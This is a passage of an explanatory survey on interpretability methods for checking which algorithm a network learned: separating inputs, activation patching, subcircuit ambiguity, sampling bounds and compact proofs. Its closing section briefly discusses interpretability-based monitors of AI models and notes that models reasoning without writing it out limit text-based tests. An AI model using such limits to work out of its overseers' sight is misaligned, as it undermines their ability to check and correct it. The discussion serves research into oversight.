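These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, who predicted something different. A sign that distinguishes networks with different rules doesn't necessarily predict whether one model will answer a particular question correctly.

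### A visual illusion for a language model

Researchers can also use a known mechanism to choose which unusual input to try. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where to break a line. In one of their prompts, lines are limited to about 50 characters, and the last line ends with "also called" after 42. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. It gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

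The researchers first checked that the character count affects the prediction. They replaced the internal values representing a count of 42 with the average values for other counts, and the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly.

The researchers then found that the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead in records of code changes. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model stopped predicting the line break.

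Any odd insertion might disrupt the model's prediction, so the researchers also tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that caused large disruptions mostly resembled code or separators, and many of these also diverted the counting heads' attention.

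The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. The model's choice depended on how much text came after the "@@", as we would expect if the marker restarted the count. This is more specific evidence for a restarted count than a general drop in accuracy.

### Many attention patterns can solve one task

Inferring an algorithm from a single attention pattern is risky. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings of nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]". To choose the right closing bracket, a network must know which unclosed bracket opened most recently.

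They prove a result about two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair that has already closed shouldn't affect the next bracket. Let $u$ be the total that one such pair adds to the second layer's attention output, and $v$ the total from the rest of the string. If we insert the pair $n$ times, the output becomes

$$v + nu$$

The network then rescales this vector to a fixed length. If $u$ isn't zero, the vector's direction approaches that of $u$ as $n$ grows, and the contribution of $v$, which carries the information about which bracket is still open, shrinks toward zero. Under some technical conditions, a network that works at every length must therefore have $u = 0$, so the contributions of the two brackets cancel.

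Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. Wen and colleagues prove that even a transformer with uniform attention can generate nested strings of any length. This result may explain why some of Li and colleagues' networks approximated the nested rule without a violation-tracking head, and it shows that flattening attention doesn't make the rule impossible to apply.

Attention patterns also varied widely between trained networks. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starts and measured the squared difference between pairs of attention patterns on the same string. The difference averaged 2.20 for networks with position vectors and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the networks were at least 97% accurate on ordinary strings. When the researchers fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so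 how much the patterns vary depends on the design.

The different patterns don't prove that the networks ran one algorithm in different ways. Many of the networks did poorly on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, so some may have learned different procedures that work only on short strings.

A better internal measurement did help predict these failures. Networks whose matched brackets came closer to cancelling out tended to do better on long strings. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on those strings.

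### The carry that was probably a digit

An activation-patching test can also fail to distinguish between two explanations. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of interpreting language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to find where Llama-3.1 8B represents the carry in two-digit addition.

Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25. The units add up to 12, so there is a carry and the answer is 42. Researchers can copy an internal value into this run from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If that value represents the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

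In their first test, the two sums had the same tens digits and differed in whether the units produced a carry. The results suggested that the model represented the carry in its middle layers. But in such pairs, the carry completely determines how the tens digit of the answer changes. Copying the carry and copying the finished tens digit therefore give the same result:

| Original sum | Sum that supplies the value | If the value is the carry | If the value is the answer's tens digit |
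|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

The second row distinguishes between the explanations, much as a separating input distinguishes between candidate algorithms. When Mueller and colleagues used randomly chosen sums, the carry explanation failed completely. They conclude that the value they found was probably the answer's tens digit.

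The model might still represent the carry in a form that the method can't detect. But this result shows that a causal effect is not enough to identify what an internal value represents. The pairs of inputs must also rule out other values that change at the same time. Quirke and colleagues' tests on small adders partly guarded against this problem by including control patches that left the carry unchanged.

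### Too many explanations for XOR

Even exhaustive testing can leave many possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on a small XOR network, and both passed every patching test. They also searched the network for every *subcircuit*, a set of neurons and connections that still works after the rest are removed.

They found 85 subcircuits with perfect accuracy. They then listed the ways to interpret each subcircuit's neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subcircuit. The two candidate algorithms matched the network in a total of 159 ways.

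The problem generally grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of subcircuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the tasks left it with less spare capacity. But no network in the main size comparison had only one subcircuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest subcircuit didn't reliably narrow the candidates to one.

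XOR has only four possible inputs, which makes it unusually easy for different explanations to fit. The researchers trained some networks with small random changes to the inputs, but this didn't remove the ambiguity. They also found 3,209 working subcircuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs beyond tiny logical tasks.

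Unusual inputs don't always help to choose between subcircuits. In a smaller replication of the XOR experiment, the experimenter replaced inputs such as (0, 1) with (0, 10), but the two leading subcircuits were still too close to tell apart. When the experimenter trained the network without noise, one subcircuit matched the full network better on slightly altered inputs and another matched it better on much larger ones, so which explanation looked best depended on the choice of unusual inputs.

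## Whether these tests can verify that the intended procedure was learned

Suppose a developer wants a network to follow a particular procedure, such as the nested rule, and the network gives that procedure's answer to every separating input. To conclude that the network learned the procedure, the developer has to assume three things:

1. A network that runs the intended procedure answers separating inputs as that procedure does.
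2. A network that runs a rival procedure answers at least some of them differently.
3. The intended procedure gives a definite answer to each of these inputs.

If all three are true, the test result shows whether the network learned the procedure, but each of them can be false.

### The network may run the procedure only within a range

A network can run the right procedure on ordinary inputs and still fail on unusual ones. Kruthoff's networks used a recognisable carry procedure on three-digit numbers but couldn't add six-digit numbers. A network may also fail on a symbol only because training never adjusted that symbol's vector.

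The best reply is to build separating inputs from familiar parts. The string "))((" has familiar symbols and a familiar length, so a failure on it is harder to attribute to unfamiliar input. Some doubt remains, though, because in Li and colleagues' training data the running tally fell below zero only in strings whose final counts were unequal. A network could have learned to detect a negative tally in a way that works only in such strings. It would then apply something like the nested rule throughout training and still accept "))((".

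A network that accepts "))((" does not follow the nested rule on all strings of up to 40 brackets, whatever the cause. The objection therefore matters only if the developer is asking the narrower question of whether the network follows the rule on strings like those in training.

### Rivals that nobody listed

A tester who considered only the equal-count and nested rules, and tested only strings that begin with a closing bracket, would have concluded that Li and colleagues' 18 first-symbol networks had learned the nested rule.

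A correct answer counts against every procedure that would have answered differently, including those nobody thought of. The list of candidate procedures only helps the tester choose inputs. The tester can also check for procedures that aren't on the list by adding varied inputs that no candidate suggested, and by searching for inputs on which separately trained networks disagree.

Detailed outputs also help, because few other procedures would produce the exact five-digit number that Zhu and colleagues predicted after changing a carry.

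No such test can rule out a procedure that differs from the intended one only on inputs nobody tried, or one that gives the same answer as the intended procedure on every input, as the two ways of computing $2x + 2$ do. A developer who only wants to predict the network's answers can ignore the second kind, but it could matter to someone who plans to edit the network or train it further.

### Inputs with no right answer

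The intended procedure may not define an answer for an abnormal input. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) gave such inputs to language models that classify text. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers scrambled the second sentence, for example by sorting its words alphabetically. They argue that none of the three labels is then correct, because the result isn't a sentence.

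RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, gave the same label in 79% of cases after the words were sorted. Its average confidence was about 95%. Gupta and colleagues think a reliable model should pick a label at random, with low confidence. That is a reasonable standard for reliability, but it doesn't follow from any particular procedure for comparing sentences. A model that understood sentences perfectly might guess, refuse to answer, or try to put the words back in order.

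As with the prompt "bbaab", a test can still be informative if the candidate procedures imply definite outputs. A procedure that ignores word order must give the same label after the words are sorted. RoBERTa changed its label in 21% of cases, which rules out a strict version of this procedure. But it kept its label in the other 79%, and a label chosen at random from the three options would match the original only a third of the time, so the result is good evidence that RoBERTa relies heavily on which words appear.

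A model could also keep its label on a scrambled input by working out the original sentence. This was hard for people, who chose the right label 35% of the time after trying to reconstruct the scrambled inputs, compared with 77% on the original sentences. A language model might be better at unscrambling, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

Gupta and colleagues found that models trained only on shuffled text did nearly as well on ordinary text as models trained normally, so accuracy on ordinary text would not have revealed that a model had learned an unintended procedure.

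A tester can ensure that there is a right answer by using valid sentences. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. A model that ignores word order can't distinguish this pair from two copies of the same sentence.

### Training a network to reject invalid input

Gupta and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to recognise invalid text. They scrambled half of the training examples in nine ways, gave the results a new label, "invalid", and trained the model on these and the original data. The model then rejected 97.1% of the invalid examples on the sentence-pair task, and from 95% to almost 100% across five datasets.

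The abstract says that this caused no drop in performance, but the paper's figures show small drops on four of the five datasets. The largest drop in accuracy, from 87.3% to 85.4%, was on the sentence-pair task.

The researchers also trained models on one kind of invalid text at a time and tested them on the others. The table gives the percentage of invalid examples that each model rejected. For the last two columns, they removed or replaced the half of the words that mattered least to the original model's prediction.

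| Kind of invalid text in training | Shuffled | Words removed | Words replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 99% | 29% | 41% |
| Shuffled | 100% | 33% | 49% |
| Words removed | 94% | 95% | 83% |
| Words replaced at random | 49% | 19% | 99% |

A model that had learned what makes a sentence meaningful should have done well across each row. Most of these models seem instead to have learned to recognize the particular kind of damage in their training data.

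If developers can train a network's response to invalid input with little effect on its ordinary accuracy, a good response may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary input. A model could reject scrambled sentences and still judge normal ones mostly by which words they contain. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether the retrained models relied more on word order in ordinary sentences, so their experiment doesn't show whether retraining changed the underlying procedure.

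The same could happen with brackets. Suppose a developer adds strings like "))((" to the training data and labels them ill-formed. The network might learn the nested rule, or it might keep comparing the counts and also learn to reject any string that begins with a closing bracket. Either network would pass a test on more strings like "))((", but the second would wrongly accept "())(".

Separating inputs lose much of their value once a developer trains on them. A tester needs to know what was in the training data and to hold out whole kinds of input, because holding out a few examples of each kind would miss the failures in the table. This is practical for a small network trained on a synthetic task, but much harder for a commercial language model.

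### What a thousand passes show

Suppose a network gives the wrong answer to a fraction $p$ of inputs. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently at random, the network passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, we set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

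The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. This value of $p$ is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

If a network passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. A network with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. But a network that fails 0.3% of the time would still give about 3,000 wrong answers in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million passes without a failure.

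The bound applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. For example, Li and colleagues used strings of 2 to 40 brackets, but only about one in 500,000 would have 40 brackets under their sampling method. A network that failed on every 40-bracket string would still have a 99.8% chance of passing 1,000 tests.

The tester must also choose the network before seeing the results. Three of Li and colleagues' 270 networks rejected all 1,000 withheld strings, as the nested rule requires. This doesn't establish that each of the three has a failure rate below 0.3%, because we would expect 13 or 14 networks to pass by luck if all 270 had a failure rate of exactly 0.3%. Testing the three again on new strings would solve this problem.

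The bound also assumes independent draws, but similar inputs tend to fail together. If a tester writes ten templates and makes 100 small variations of each, there may be only ten independent draws, which would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 26%.

### Testing every input

Sampling error disappears if the tester can try every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The researchers ran the networks on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists and found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

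Testing every list gives the strongest possible evidence about behaviour, but only for lists of four numbers in that range. Such testing quickly becomes impossible for longer lists, since there would be about $10^{36}$ lists of 20 numbers. Even a complete table of answers doesn't identify the algorithm, as the clock and pizza networks showed.

### Proofs from the mechanism

Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers every input without running the network on each one. They first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 12 gets roughly 12 times as much weight as 10.

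The researchers then used this structure to reduce the number of cases. For example, they proved that a network of this type must get [5, 9, 2, 7] right if it is right on certain simpler lists. These lists, such as [5, 9, 5, 7] and [9, 2, 2, 7], keep the largest number (9) and the last number (7) and contain at most one other number from the original. There are far fewer of these simpler lists, and the same ones can be used to check many originals.

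Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. Shorter proofs make more such assumptions, so they guarantee less:

| Method | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder worst case | 2 million | 34.9% |

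The networks are equally accurate in every row. Only the amount that the researchers could prove changes.

The methods in the last two rows handle a sum such as $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ differently. Finding the smallest value of each part separately and adding the two bounds the sum's smallest value with little compute. This bound is valid, but the two minima may occur at different values of $y$, which can't happen in a real input. If $g$ depends mostly on $y$, the researchers can move its average over $z$ into the first part. That removes most of the error and doubles the guarantee with about the same compute.

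Errors of this kind are the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Gross and colleagues tried approximating several of the network's matrices separately. The actual error was small, but the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up.

The theorem is about the model's accuracy, not its algorithm. Running the model on every list gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding of how the model works. The evidence for the explanation is that it allows a much shorter proof with a guarantee that is still fairly high. A false explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof includes a check of the explanation against the weights.

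This makes proofs useful for comparing explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. They could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either of two earlier accounts of how such networks work. Their own, fuller account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking it took a third of the time needed to run every input. For the remaining networks, a weak guarantee could mean that they work differently or that the account leaves out too much detail.

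Later work extended the method to parts of a network that Gross and colleagues had left out. Their transformers had only attention, whereas most networks also have layers of neurons that output zero for negative inputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain how such a layer doubles angles in the pizza networks. In the notation used for those networks earlier, with $\text{ReLU}(t)$ meaning $t$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

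$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The right-hand side is the pizza score without its confidence factor. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, at its own value of $\phi$, and the layer sums the rectangles. The researchers could therefore bound the layer's error from the spacing of the rectangles, without running all 3,481 pairs.

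People have to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them. The method uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that breaks the activity in all of a model's layers into a shared set of features. The proof treats each feature separately and adds an error term for interactions between features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the error terms were too large to give a useful guarantee about the whole model, but the method did give one for a single layer.

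A proof also needs a formal statement of what the network should do, so it doesn't avoid the problem of inputs with no right answer. A researcher could instead try to prove that the network gives the same output as a particular candidate algorithm, including on out-of-specification inputs. Such a proof would cover every input in the chosen range, not just those tested.

### What a network learns quickly next

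Unlike proofs and separating inputs, Morrison and colleagues' method doesn't depend on differences in the answers, so it can be used on the two ways of computing $2x + 2$. If a network doubles and then adds 2, it should be able to switch to $4x + 2$ by changing one step, but $4x + 4$ would take two changes. If it adds 1 and then doubles, $4x + 4$ takes one change and $4x + 2$ takes two. Which of these functions the network learns faster is therefore a clue to the algorithm it started with.

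Morrison and colleagues tested each network on six pairs of new functions like these and assigned it an algorithm only if at least five pairs favoured that algorithm. If each pair's result had been a coin flip, about 22 of their 100 networks would have met this standard, but 67 did. When they chose different sets of pairs, the classifications agreed about 85% of the time. The method evidently measures a real difference between the networks.

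It is less clear that the difference is in the algorithm. The researchers built a tiny network by hand whose parts double the input and then add 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned $4x + 2$ faster than $4x + 4$, as expected. When they started again from the same network but added a penalty that kept its weights close to one another, it learned $4x + 4$ faster, so the method now implied that the network added first.

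Morrison and colleagues say one could either conclude that the method gave the wrong answer for the second learning rule or accept that a network's algorithm depends partly on how it learns. The second view may be useful for thinking about brains, which keep learning. But it is poorly suited to verifying a finished network, because how that network computes its answers doesn't depend on any training it might get later.

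The method also can't rule out an unlisted algorithm, because it only tests which of the listed ones a network resembles more. The researchers add that it can't be used on a network that no longer learns, and that it may require too much training data for the largest language models.

### Large language models

For a large language model, a tester usually has neither a short specification nor a complete list of candidate algorithms, and the explanation that a proof would need doesn't exist. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how its models work, found this difficult, and now focuses on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider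 them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Tests that rely only on a model's text may also become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Using only text, a tester can't change a carry that the model never writes down.

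Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding large models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier examples of tangled neurons came mainly from fixable problems with architecture and tools. If this is right, finding candidate algorithms inside large models should become much easier. A guarantee would still require bounds on what the neurons do together, and Gross and colleagues' proofs lost most of their strength at that step, even for a one-layer network.
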